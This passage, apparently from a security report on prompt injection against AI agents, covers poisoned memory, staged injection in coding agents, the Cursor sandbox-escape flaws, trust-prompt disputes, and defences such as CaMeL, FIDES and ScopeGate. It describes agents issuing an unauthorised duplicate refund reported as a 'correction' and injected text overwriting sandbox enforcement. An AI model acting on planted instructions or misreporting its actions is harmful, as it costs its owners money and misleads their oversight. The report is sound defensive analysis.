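*ClawMMU* also identifies a difficulty that older systems didn't face. Agents can return to a saved checkpoint, so an owner who withdraws a harmful note might bring it back by restoring last week's checkpoint.

### Memory that changes later tasks

Xu and colleagues measured what happens once a harmful note is in an agent's memory. They gave agents pairs of tools that did the same job, one labelled safe and the other risky, and told them to prefer the safe one. They then had each agent store a preference for the risky tool, cleared the conversation and assigned a harmless task. Only memory carried over, so any effect on the new task had to come from it.

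The experiments used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. The ranges below cover all six combinations of model and kit. The rate was 0% in all six when there was no stored preference or a stored preference for the safe tool.

| What the stored note caused | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Use of the risky tool in a later task | 97.2–100% |
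| Skipping or reordering of safety steps, such as a check before a payment | 52.8–69.4% |
| Use of risky tools across different kinds of task | 97.2–100% |
| Continued use of the risky tool over a long series of tasks | 100% |
| Return to the risky tool after the user had asked for safe ones | 100% |

In the last row, the user's correction left the stored note in place, and the agent went back to following it. To repair the agent, the user would have to delete the note, which requires knowing that it exists.

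Storing 100 harmless notes beside the harmful one made little difference. GPT-5 mini still chose the risky tool in 91.7% of trials, and Gemini chose it in 100%. Summarising the conversation before storing it helped more. The harmful preference survived in only 61.1% to 63.9% of cases, though the attack succeeded whenever it did.

The agents behind these figures were partly doing as they were told. The user sent the harmful preference in a message and asked the agent to save it, and the system prompt in the paper's appendix tells the agent to follow the user's stored preferences. A rate near 100% under those conditions shows that memory can control tool choice, but the experiment didn't test how often a stranger's web page could get such a preference stored.

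Xu and colleagues tested a defence that stored the system's rules separately from the user's preferences and added an instruction that the rules always take priority. With LangChain, the attack's success rate fell to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. With LlamaIndex, it was 5.6% for GPT-5 mini, 58.3% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. The attacker had no access to the rules in any of these trials, but the agents received both the rule and the preference and sometimes followed the preference.

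### Staged injection in two coding agents

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the earlier part of the route, from planted text to the agent's own actions. The paper studies staged injection, in which the planted text works through at least two connected steps while the agent continues the user's task. The targets were Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex running GPT-5.5.

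The team recorded 320 harmless runs for each agent, across eight kinds of work such as handling orders, reviewing code and keeping project notes. It then used a set of models to analyze each run and design an attack for it. The team fixed each attack's text before the agent repeated the task, so the attacker couldn't adapt during the run. Each attack used one of six surfaces: skills, tool descriptions, tool results, memory, existing files or new files. An observation-only attacker can write to some of these at most, since skills, tool descriptions and memory are parts of the agent.

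After human review, 479 attacks remained, 240 on Claude Code and 239 on Codex. Of these, 62 took two steps, 237 took three, and 180 took four or more. In 387 cases, the agent still delivered everything the user had asked for, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

One of these attacks arrived in a tool result, and the attacker had no access to the payment system. An agent was comparing a shop's refunds with its orders, and the response to a genuine refund included a false notice that an earlier refund to another customer had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, and all three matched. It then sent that customer a second refund of $3,612.59 and described it in its report as a correction.

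Of the seven attack goals, the most relevant to the check above is getting the agent to write attacker-influenced content into lasting state that can affect later runs. Some attacks with this goal succeeded against both agents. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent has written the content, whereas Xu and colleagues start with the content already stored. Together, the two studies make it plausible that an observation-only attacker could get content stored and then affect later runs through it, but neither measures how often such an attacker could do both.

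The 479 attacks don't give a success rate either, because the team kept only attacks that worked and could try again with a new design after a failure. The team says the numbers don't measure how common such attacks would be. It also treats permission enforcement as trusted, and ran every action on outside systems through simulated tools with fixed permission checks. An agent in these tests could therefore be led to misuse its permissions but had no opportunity to loosen them.

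On the same data, Liu and colleagues tried applying Biba's rule to every action, blocking any that depended on a source an attacker could have reached. This blocked between 84% and 100% of the actions that should have gone ahead, because ordinary work depends on the same files and tool results. Their own method, Path-Aligned Attribution, asks a model whether each source had a legitimate role in the action. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, it caught 86% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked only 6% to 8% of the legitimate ones. But it still missed about one harmful action in seven, even though none of the attacks was designed to fool it, so it can't support a claim that the attacker is unable to change something.

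### The Cursor flaws

In the studies so far, the permission checks themselves stayed out of reach because the researchers assumed or arranged it. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, relied on the same assumption but didn't fully enforce it. Version 2 ran the agent's commands in a sandbox by default, without asking the programmer to approve each one. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agent from writing outside the project.

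*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, describes two flaws in this arrangement. In CVE-2026-50548, the sandbox's limits depended partly on a value that the model supplied. In CVE-2026-50549, the editor could misjudge whether a file was inside the project. With either flaw, text that the agent had only read, in a web search result or a tool server's response, could lead to changes in the program that enforced the sandbox. Later commands could then run without a sandbox. The programmer only had to make an ordinary request that caused the agent to read the text.

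Ravia gives this timeline for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Cato reports both flaws to Cursor |
| 23 February | Cursor rejects the reports |
| 26 February | Cato appeals to Cursor's security team, which reopens them |
| 2 April | Cursor releases version 3.0, which fixes both flaws |
| 5 June | The flaws receive their CVE numbers |
| 1 July | Cato publishes its report |

Ravia reports that Cursor explained the rejection by saying its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even when the server was a standard, harmless integration. The exclusion is reasonable for malicious servers, because a programmer who installs one has handed control to an attacker, and an editor can offer only limited protection after that. The server in this case was harmless, but it passed on text from other people, as a mail server does, and those people needed no control over the server.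 The exclusion also didn't cover web search results, which Ravia names as another way in.

Excluding tool servers from the threat model changed which reports Cursor accepted, but not what the agent could overwrite. The flaws remained in the product until 2 April, six weeks after Cato reported them.

NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes the problem more broadly, as what "a malicious agent" could do, and doesn't mention tool servers or injected text. This description is more useful because the sandbox has to contain the agent whatever the reason for its behaviour. The entry gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while Cato gives 9.8 for both flaws, and both scores count as critical.

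There is good evidence that the flaws existed, since Cursor fixed both, but weaker evidence that they endangered users. Ravia reports no test of how often the agent obeyed the planted text, and no attack by criminals. Cato is also the only source for the vendor's reason for the rejection. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* repeats the main dates but relies on Cato's report.

The case also shows a weakness in the check. A developer who listed what Cursor's agent was supposed to be able to change would have listed the project folder and never marked the sandbox program. The check works only if the list covers everything the operating system would actually let the agent change, including through mistakes in the sandbox.

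### Assumptions that the system has to enforce

A threat model can safely just state that the attacker doesn't control the model's weights if neither the agent's tools nor any program that reads the agent's files could alter them. But if the attacker could reach a component through the agent, some mechanism has to enforce the assumption that the attacker can't change it.

| Component | What has to be true of the system |
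|---|---|
| Permissions and settings | The agent's account can't write them, and no output of the model can widen them |
| Sandbox or command checker | The agent's account can't write the program or the files it depends on |
| Tool list and descriptions | Only a person or a trusted installer can change them |
| Standing instructions | The agent can't write them, or a person approves each change |
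| Records used to check claims | The agent can read them but not write them |
| Memory | Each note keeps a label for its origin, which the agent can't raise |

Memory needs different treatment because an agent that can't write to its memory gets little use from it. The realistic choice is to assume an attacker can write to it too, and to limit what its contents can authorise. A note that the user prefers short emails can do little harm, but one saying that payments no longer need checking should have no effect, whoever appears to have written it.

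An instruction in the system prompt doesn't count as a mechanism for any of these rows. It may greatly lower the risk, as it did for GPT-5 mini in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but the same instruction did nothing for Gemini with LlamaIndex.

To test the rows without waiting for a model to misbehave, developers can replace the model with a short script that sends tool calls straight to the control logic and tries to overwrite each protected component. The script never refuses, so if an overwrite fails, the system must have blocked it. The script needs to try unusual values as well as ordinary ones, because one of the two Cursor flaws, CVE-2026-50548, appeared only when the model replaced a default value.

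## Is the workspace inside or outside the boundary?

In the six-component example, how much a stranger's comment could affect depended on whether the agent could write its own settings file. Real coding agents often read such a file from the project folder, along with standing instructions and a list of tool servers to start. In a cloned project, a stranger may have written all of them.

Like the cloned README, these configuration files are external evidence in a folder that the user authorised the agent to work on. But they also directly set the agent's tools or permissions, so a stranger who wrote them isn't an observation-only attacker. Most vendors deal with this by asking the user whether to trust the folder. Security researchers dispute how much a "yes" should cover.

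### What a trust prompt covers

The workspace trust prompt comes from ordinary code editors. A programmer who opens a new folder in Theia IDE is asked whether they trust the people who wrote its files. The question is about people because few programmers could vouch for every file. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, which documents the same feature in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), advises users to trust a folder if they trust the project's authors and maintainers.

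Coding agents have adopted the idea. According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't yet trusted. Gemini CLI lets the user trust the folder, trust its parent folder and everything in it, or refuse, according to Google's *Trusted Folders* documentation. Both normally save the answer, so the user decides once per folder.

The products differ in what they hold back until then. The table summarises the vendors' current documentation, including Snowflake's *Security* for its desktop coding agent, CoCo Desktop. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set points in a session.

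| Product | What waits for trust | What works without it |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Agents, terminal, tasks, debugging, some settings and extensions | Reading and editing files |
| Claude Code | Rules that let the agent act without asking, access to extra folders, most environment values, the project's approval of its own tool servers | Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt |
| Gemini CLI | Project settings, environment files, tool servers, custom commands, automatic approval of tools | The agent, with a prompt before every tool call |
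| CoCo Desktop | The agent, hooks, tool servers, project skills, instruction files | Editing and the terminal |

Bob, IBM's coding agent, has a restricted mode much like Gemini CLI's, as IBM's *Workspace trust* describes it.

Claude Code goes further and treats each line of a settings file according to what it could do. According to Anthropic, a project's prohibitions apply at once, but its permissions apply only once the user trusts the folder. This makes sense because a stranger who adds a prohibition can do little harm beyond obstructing work. Some settings never take effect from a project's files, even in a trusted folder. Since version 2.1.257, these have included the mode that skips permission prompts. So even for one product, the whole folder can't be classified as simply inside or outside the boundary.

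### The vendors' case

Only the user is likely to know where a folder came from. The agent often can't tell whether the files are a company's own code or something a programmer just downloaded. Zed's editor opens every folder in a restricted mode, and the company says this is to let users choose "based on their own threat model and risk tolerance".

A coding agent also can't do much with a project that it treats as hostile. To fix a bug, it usually has to run tests that the project's authors wrote. Someone who can plant a malicious settings file can often plant a malicious test as well, so ignoring the settings file would block only one method of attack. Snowflake describes its agent's ability to run commands and edit files as "an inherent property of the product, not a defect", and makes users responsible for defending against prompt injection in the material they supply.

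Project settings also have an ordinary purpose. A team can commit a settings file to its shared repository so that everyone gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. If agents ignored such files, every programmer would have to recreate the settings by hand.

These arguments are strong for a folder that the user or a colleague wrote, but weaker for a project the user cloned to evaluate.

The comparison with editors also helps the vendors less than it seems to. In VS Code, a programmer can read an unfamiliar project in restricted mode before deciding whether to trust it. Microsoft warns that an agent could bring any file into its context, which risks prompt injection, and advises users to stay in restricted mode until they have reviewed the project. But someone who wants the agent to review the project has to trust the folder first. Gemini CLI avoids this problem because its agent still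 runs in restricted mode, although it has to ask before using each tool.

### The researchers' case

Security researchers argue that users can consent only to what they could see. Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Once the user accepted, all four could start tool servers that the project had defined. "Yes" was the default answer in all four, so the user could accept by pressing Enter.

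Gemini CLI's prompt listed the servers by name, while Cursor CLI's warned about them without listing them. The prompts in Claude Code and Copilot CLI contained only a general question about trusting the folder.

Claude Code's trust dialog told users more before version 2.1. It warned that the project's tool servers could run code, and it let users trust the folder with those servers switched off. The later dialog asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But a tool server runs with all of the user's privileges, so it can reach files anywhere on the machine.

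Anthropic declined the report on the grounds that accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's whole configuration. Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there, and objects only that the dialog leaves out what the user is agreeing to.

That objection seems right, but better wording would help only people who read the prompt, and Utevsky says developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week. Two of the report's proposals depend less on careful reading. Products could ignore tool server approvals that come from inside the project, and could ask about servers in a separate prompt with refusal as the default.

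According to Anthropic's current documentation, a project's tool servers have their own approval prompt, though some sessions skip it, and a cloned project can't approve its own servers until the user trusts the folder. That last rule doesn't cover the situation in Utevsky's report, where the user has already accepted the general prompt.

Clicking "yes" changes what the agent will do with a file but not where the file came from. A programmer may have good reason to trust a project's maintainers and still not know who contributed a particular script, which remains external evidence by origin.

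### Flaws that vendors accept

Vendors and researchers agree that a project's files shouldn't be able to run anything before the user has answered the dialog. According to Utevsky, Anthropic considers the boundary violated if code runs before the dialog, and working properly if code runs after it. Anthropic has fixed several flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the dialog.

| What went wrong | Fixed in version |
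|---|---|
| Tool servers started before the dialog appeared | 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code ran version-control commands before the dialog, and the project's configuration could add commands of its own | 2.0.71 |
| Claude Code applied project settings that could run commands before the dialog | 2.0.71 |
| A project setting made Claude Code skip the dialog | 2.1.53 |
| A project could pass for a folder the user had already trusted, so the dialog never appeared | 2.1.84 |

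The first and fourth rows come from Utevsky, the second and third from Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, and the last from Rapid7.

In these cases, the program failed to enforce an agreed boundary. A tester can show that it acted too early, and the vendor can fix that without changing its view of what trust means. Utevsky's own report is about where the boundary should lie. The program did what Anthropic intended, so demonstrating the same behaviour again wouldn't settle the dispute.

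An agreed boundary can still be hard to enforce. Nizry found that Anthropic had removed one early command in version 2.0.34, but version 2.0.50 still ran five others before the user answered. VS Code and the JetBrains editors needed fixes for a very similar flaw several years earlier. One likely reason is that programs often inspect a folder before showing the user anything, and even a harmless-looking inspection can execute instructions in the folder's configuration.

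### The Wiz disclosure

On 8 July 2026, the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a report that tested both positions on six products. It describes how a file in the project could be a link to a file elsewhere on the user's machine. The agent would then change the linked file, even though the user had not approved a change to that file.

| Product | User's chance to stop the change | Vendor's response by 8 July |
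|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt that named only the project file | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | A prompt that named only the project file | Fixed it |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt that named only the project file | Fixed it |
| Amazon Q Developer | None, only an undo button afterwards | Fixed it |
| Windsurf | None, only a chance to reject the change afterwards | Acknowledged the report |
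| Augment | None | Acknowledged the report |

The flaw in Cursor has the same CVE number as one of the two that Cato reported.

Anthropic rejected the report within a day as "outside our current threat model". It reasoned that the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. In Wiz's tests of Claude Code, the model had identified the real file in its reasoning, but the prompt shown to the user did not name it.

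The file that changed was outside the folder, so the user's trust in the folder didn't cover the change. Only the user's approval of the edit could have covered it, and the approval prompt named a different file. Anthropic now documents a "working directory boundary", under which Claude Code in manual mode asks before its file tools write outside the folder. By that rule, the flaw looks more like a failure to enforce an agreed boundary than a dispute about where to put it. The case against Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf and Augment is simpler, because those products made the change before the user approved anything.

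In Anthropic's defence, someone who persuades a user to trust a malicious project may have other ways to run code on the machine. The flaw may therefore have added less danger than its worst outcome suggests, which is a reason to rate it as less severe, but the prompt was still inaccurate.

Anthropic added to its reply on 7 July, the day before publication, telling Wiz that a warning about such links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz's table lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and Wiz doesn't explain the discrepancy. By Anthropic's account, it had already added a protection, which it described as "proactive security hardening", against the behaviour it later classed as outside its threat model.

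Claude Code now does more than warn. According to Anthropic, its editing tools refuse to write to a link. A write can still leave the folder by other routes, such as a linked directory. When Claude Code asks the user about such a write, the prompt names the real destination. Users evidently can't tell from an out-of-scope label whether a vendor will change the behaviour.

Wiz also says that "the majority of vendors" fixed the flaw, but by its own count only three of the six had done so by the time it published. Those three evidently thought the behaviour worth changing. They may still share Anthropic's broader view of trusted folders, because a company can hold that view and still want its prompts to name the right file.

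### Changes after the user has answered

A project's contents keep changing after the user has trusted the folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a maintainer who trusts the folder containing their open-source project. Months later, a stranger proposes a change, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch (a separate version of the project) to review it. Opening Claude Code on that branch started a program the stranger had specified in the project's configuration. The maintainer didn't have to ask the agent anything, so the model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference.

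Anthropic answered that Claude Code was "working as designed". Trusting a folder covers its configuration and any content the user later checks out into it, including other branches. Anthropic noted that VS Code follows the same rule, and it considered protection against a malicious branch or pull request outside the trust prompt's threat model.

Immersive Labs accepts that this is a correct account of Anthropic's threat model but argues that the threat model is wrong. It says trusting a project isn't the same as trusting "every branch anyone ever opens against this repository". The appeal to the user's decision seems weakest in this case, because the harmful file didn't exist when the maintainer decided to trust the project. In the Wiz case, a careful user could at least have inspected the folder before trusting it.

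Immersive Labs suggests that when the user grants trust, the product should record a fingerprint of each configuration file that can run code. If a fingerprint no longer matches when the agent next starts, the product would name the changed file and ask for trust again. Immersive Labs acknowledges that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored fingerprints, and that users would click through some of the new prompts. The check also wouldn't help with a malicious README, because the fingerprints cover only configuration. But it would have warned the maintainer before the stranger's program started.

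CoCo Desktop already does something similar. Snowflake says that the product prompts the user again when a tool server's configuration changes, although in some cases it reloads the new configuration silently. It doesn't prompt again when skills or hooks change. Vendors can evidently ask users to reconsider their decision without abandoning folder trust, though each added prompt makes the others easier to ignore.

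### Runs with no user present

Companies also run coding agents automatically, for example to review every change an outsider proposes. Nobody is there to answer a trust prompt, so a vendor can't justify what happens by saying the user agreed to it.

Gemini CLI used to trust the workspace folder automatically in unattended runs. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (24 April 2026) explains that a malicious project could use this to run code through its own configuration, and rates the flaw's severity at the maximum of 10.0. From version 0.39.1, someone has to trust the folder explicitly before an unattended run loads the project's configuration. Google made the change knowing that it would break some existing workflows.

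The same update fixed a more ordinary enforcement bug, one that didn't depend on how trust was defined. In the mode that approves tool calls automatically, Gemini CLI had ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run, so an operator who permitted one harmless command could have unknowingly allowed them all.

Google's new rule for unattended runs changes the meaning of trust, but less than it may appear to. If a workflow handles only contributions from trusted collaborators, its owner sets a variable that declares the folder trusted. If it handles contributions from strangers, the GitHub Advisory Database tells the owner to follow Google's security guidance and then set the same variable. Either way, the owner is still approving files that nobody has written yet, much like the maintainer in the Immersive Labs report. The rule is an improvement because a person now has to make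 that decision, with a warning about what it involves.

Google also says that folder trust is off by default and that, when it is on, an unattended run stops in an untrusted folder. This seems to conflict with the advisory, which says that every unattended workflow needs an explicit decision. Operators would benefit from testing how their own version behaves.

An earlier version of Claude Code's documentation stated that non-interactive runs disable trust verification, and Anthropic now describes the trust dialog only for interactive sessions. Utevsky reports that Anthropic's official GitHub action, which runs Claude Code in automated workflows, also enables a project's tool servers automatically. A stranger's pull request could then start a program on a company's build machine with access to the machine's credentials. Utevsky advises companies not to run the agent this way on unreviewed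 pull requests.

Researchers from the security company Novee tested such workflows in the vendors' own code repositories, with default configurations, and presented the results in August 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue posted by an outsider could start an attack on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic released several patches and assigned the problem a CVE number.

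In OpenAI's workflow, the weak point was AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions in the workspace. An agent at one stage could write an attacker's instructions into the file, and an agent at a later stage would read them as its own. OpenAI separated the stages in its own workflow and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Underhill says other companies with similar workflows may still be exposed.

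## What can be guaranteed against an attacker limited to observations?

Now that OpenAI has documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, companies with similar workflows have to work out what an agent can safely do after reading such a file. Proofs like the permission bound can provide part of the answer, since they hold whatever the attacker writes.

A proof gives stronger assurance than a low attack success rate because an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repeated attempts do not weaken the invoice agent's $5,000 limit.

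But the permission bound still lets the invoice agent lose $15,000 a day. Designers can lower this maximum loss by controlling which calls the agent makes, which data may reach each call, or which values each call may contain.

### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading all the earlier observations, so one hostile email can affect every later step. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, removes most of this dependence:

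1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no emails, files or web pages, and writes a short program made of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the date in an email, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns the value.
4. The interpreter records each value's origin and permitted readers, and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

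*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the use of two models to Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

It's easy to see why the choice of tools can't depend on observations. Let s again be the system prompt and tool metadata, and u the user's request. The planning model computes

program = F(s, u)

and no observation appears on the right-hand side. (Any random choices the model makes don't depend on observations either.) Suppose the program is a plain list of k calls. The interpreter then runs

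t₁(x₁), t₂(x₂), …, tₖ(xₖ), where xᵢ = gᵢ(u, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁)

Here, tᵢ is the name of a tool, xᵢ is its argument, and gᵢ is the program's rule for computing that argument. An attacker who edits an observation doesn't change the inputs to F, so the agent calls the same tools in the same order. But gᵢ uses observations, so the arguments can change. If a user asks the agent to send meeting minutes to the address in a shared document, anyone who can edit the document can change the address, but they can't add a call that deletes the minutes.

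The result is weaker for programs with branches and loops. In these programs, a hostile observation can select a branch, change how many times a loop runs or cause an error that stops the program early, though it can't introduce a tool that isn't in the program. These effects can also leak information. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks, one of which uses an error triggered by the attacker.

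According to the same paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Other tests have found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, ran CaMeL on five other models and found attack success of at most 0.54%. But agents using CaMeL completed only 32% to 52% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 67% to 90% for undefended agents. A stronger model doesn't necessarily avoid this drop, since Kimi-K2.5 completed 90% of the tasks without a defence and 43% with CaMeL.

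### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent plan as it goes. Every piece of data carries a provenance label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. A summary of a trusted ledger and an untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

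A policy outside the model then applies rules to these labels before each call. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it depends on trusted data alone. Another allows the agent to send data to a destination only if everyone who can read it there is on the data's list of permitted readers.

Applied simply, these rules obstruct ordinary work just as Biba's rule does, because a single untrusted email in the context makes every later call untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text:

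1. A wrapper around each tool labels the parts of its result.
2. The control logic stores any untrusted part and shows the model a variable name in its place.
3. The model chooses its next call, and may use the variable as an argument without seeing what it contains.
4. The control logic fills in the stored value, with its label, and checks the call against the policy.

For example, a user might ask the agent to forward three emails to a colleague. The model can do so without reading them, so the emails can't affect its choice of tool or recipient. The forwarded text remains untrusted, and the policy has to specify whether sending it is acceptable.

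If the model needs information about the hidden text, it can query a second model that has no tools and restrict the answer to yes or no. With n such answers, the attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ⁿ different courses of action. Costa and colleagues think a single yes or no is unlikely to be enough for an attack, and a policy may accept it. But that depends on the question. If the query is whether an invoice is genuine and the agent pays on a "yes", the attacker needs only one answer. Their experiments didn't test restricted answers.

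Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means the agent doesn't copy private data, directly or through a calculation, to a place where the attacker may see it. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker could infer from the agent's choice of calls. For example, an agent that emails a manager only when a confidential figure is high reveals something about the figure without copying it. Costa and colleagues considered a rule to prevent such inferences too restrictive, because it would essentially stop an agent that had read anything private from writing anywhere public.

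In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Hiding untrusted text without enforcing the policy reduced the number to 21, because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the policy enforced, none succeeded, although AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes that Costa and colleagues rejected after checking them by hand. The benchmark sometimes counts a call as a success even when a policy has blocked it, which may also explain the attack success rate of a fraction of a percent that Zhang and Lu recorded against CaMeL.

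The table shows the share of harmless tasks that each agent completed. "Simple labels" means the same kind of policy without hidden variables.

| AgentDojo suite | No defence, GPT-4o | Simple labels, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

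Hiding text helped in every suite except travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. The more capable o1 did better in all four suites, but it still can't complete tasks that the policy blocks. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

The perfect security result also depends on every label being correct. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in a field the system trusted. A company can't label fields this way because it has no list of future attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can paste a stranger's text into a request, so the label is wrong from the start. They also note that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone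 forgot to label it. A compromised tool server can make labels wrong too.

### Authority for each call

Labels show where a value came from but not whether the agent should use it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that giving an agent a tool doesn't authorise every use of it. An operator who gives an agent a refund tool has decided that it may issue refunds, but someone still has to decide whether it may send a particular amount to a particular account.

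Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but none, by default, checked the values in each call against an authorisation policy and refused anything the policy didn't cover. Checking the format of an account number doesn't help, because the attacker's account number has the right format too. Developers can add their own checks, and the audit didn't cover what Stripe's servers do after receiving a call.

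ScopeGate, the paper's proposed remedy, is a short program between the model and the tools:

1. It refuses any tool that the operator's policy doesn't list.
2. It checks restricted arguments, such as account numbers, against the operator's list of permitted values.
3. It requires a payment to be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For actions that mustn't run twice by accident, it requires a key from a trusted source, which limits repeats.
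5. It allows the call only if every check passes, and refuses if the gate itself hits an error.

If A is the list of permitted accounts and C is the ceiling, every payment that gets through the gate satisfies

account ∈ A and 0 ≤ amount ≤ C

whatever the model outputs. The proof needs no assumption about the agent's plan or about what the agent has read. But every payment has to pass through the gate, and neither the attacker nor the model may influence A or C. Mellafe Zuvic applies this strictly. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even if the operator drafted it with a model before the agent started.

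The tests support the design on a small scale. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, which included misspelled tool names and odd number formats. An earlier version had failed one of these tests by accepting the value "not a number", which a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch. In another test, a model acting as an adaptive attacker had 40 turns and saw the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and none succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten calls are too few to show reliably how often it would obstruct ordinary work, and the paper doesn't report completion rates on a benchmark such as AgentDojo.

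Aljumaily and colleagues tested a related monitor, which ties permissions to the user's task, on two small open models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, but the monitor blocked nearly all of these attempts, so only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded. However, the attacks were fixed in advance.

Even a perfect gate enforces only the policy it is given. If the operator puts the wrong account on the approved list, ScopeGate will approve every payment to it. The gate also cannot detect a payment tool that receives an approved account number and sends the money elsewhere.

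### What the invoice agent can still lose

Suppose the company keeps a list of its suppliers' bank accounts and a ledger of what it owes each supplier. The agent has read-only access to both.

Under a fixed plan, the agent might take the account number and amount from each invoice, request the payment and report to the owner. Fixing the plan barely helps, because the agent has few tools and the plan uses all of them. An attacker's email can supply the account number and amount, and it can make the payment step repeat by including several invoices, so the company can still lose $15,000 a day.

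The plan is safer if it takes only the supplier's name from the invoice and looks up the account in the company's list. Someone who isn't on the list then can't receive money. But this depends on the planning model writing the lookup into the program.

A label rule that requires a trusted account number would enforce the lookup, but it is harder to apply in FIDES, which treats a tool's result as untrusted if any argument is untrusted. The supplier's name came from an email, so the account number looked up with it is also untrusted, even though the list is genuine. This is technically right, because the attacker did choose the entry, so the policy has to state that a choice from the company's fixed list is acceptable. The policy that Costa and colleagues used for AgentDojo's payment tool wouldn't help, because it checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted, not the labels of the account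 and amount.

A gate like ScopeGate can get the same protection more simply by using the supplier list as its list of permitted accounts. Then it wouldn't matter how the agent found the account number.

| Rules for each payment | Most that an unlisted stranger can receive in a day | Most that listed suppliers can receive in error in a day | Can the agent pay a bill that isn't in the ledger? |
|---|---|---|---|
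| Daily limits only | $15,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Daily limits and a fixed plan that copies the account and amount from emails | $15,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Daily limits and a listed account | $0 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Daily limits, a listed account and an amount no higher than the ledger shows as owed to that supplier | $0 | $0 | No |

The total across both kinds of recipient can't exceed $15,000 in any row. The result in the last row also depends on the ledger being correct and on the payment service lowering the balance after each payment, so that the agent can't pay the same debt twice.

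The third row still allows a dishonest supplier to deliver 100 boxes and bill for 120. At $30 a box, the company owes $3,000 and receives an invoice for $3,600. The supplier is on the list and the amount is under $5,000, so the agent pays the extra $600. Only comparing the invoice with the ledger prevents this. But the agent then has to refer to the owner any bill that the ledger doesn't yet show, and handling those bills may be a large part of the work the company wanted it to do.

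None of these rules stops the agent from putting a false statement in its report to the owner. CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that change only the agent's text. FIDES can at least keep the untrusted label on the statement, so the owner's screen could show, for example, that new bank details came from an outside email.

### Attacks on the policy

Most tests of these defences use attacks that predate the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters and specially trained models once looked strong in such tests too. They cite Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve defences of that sort and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

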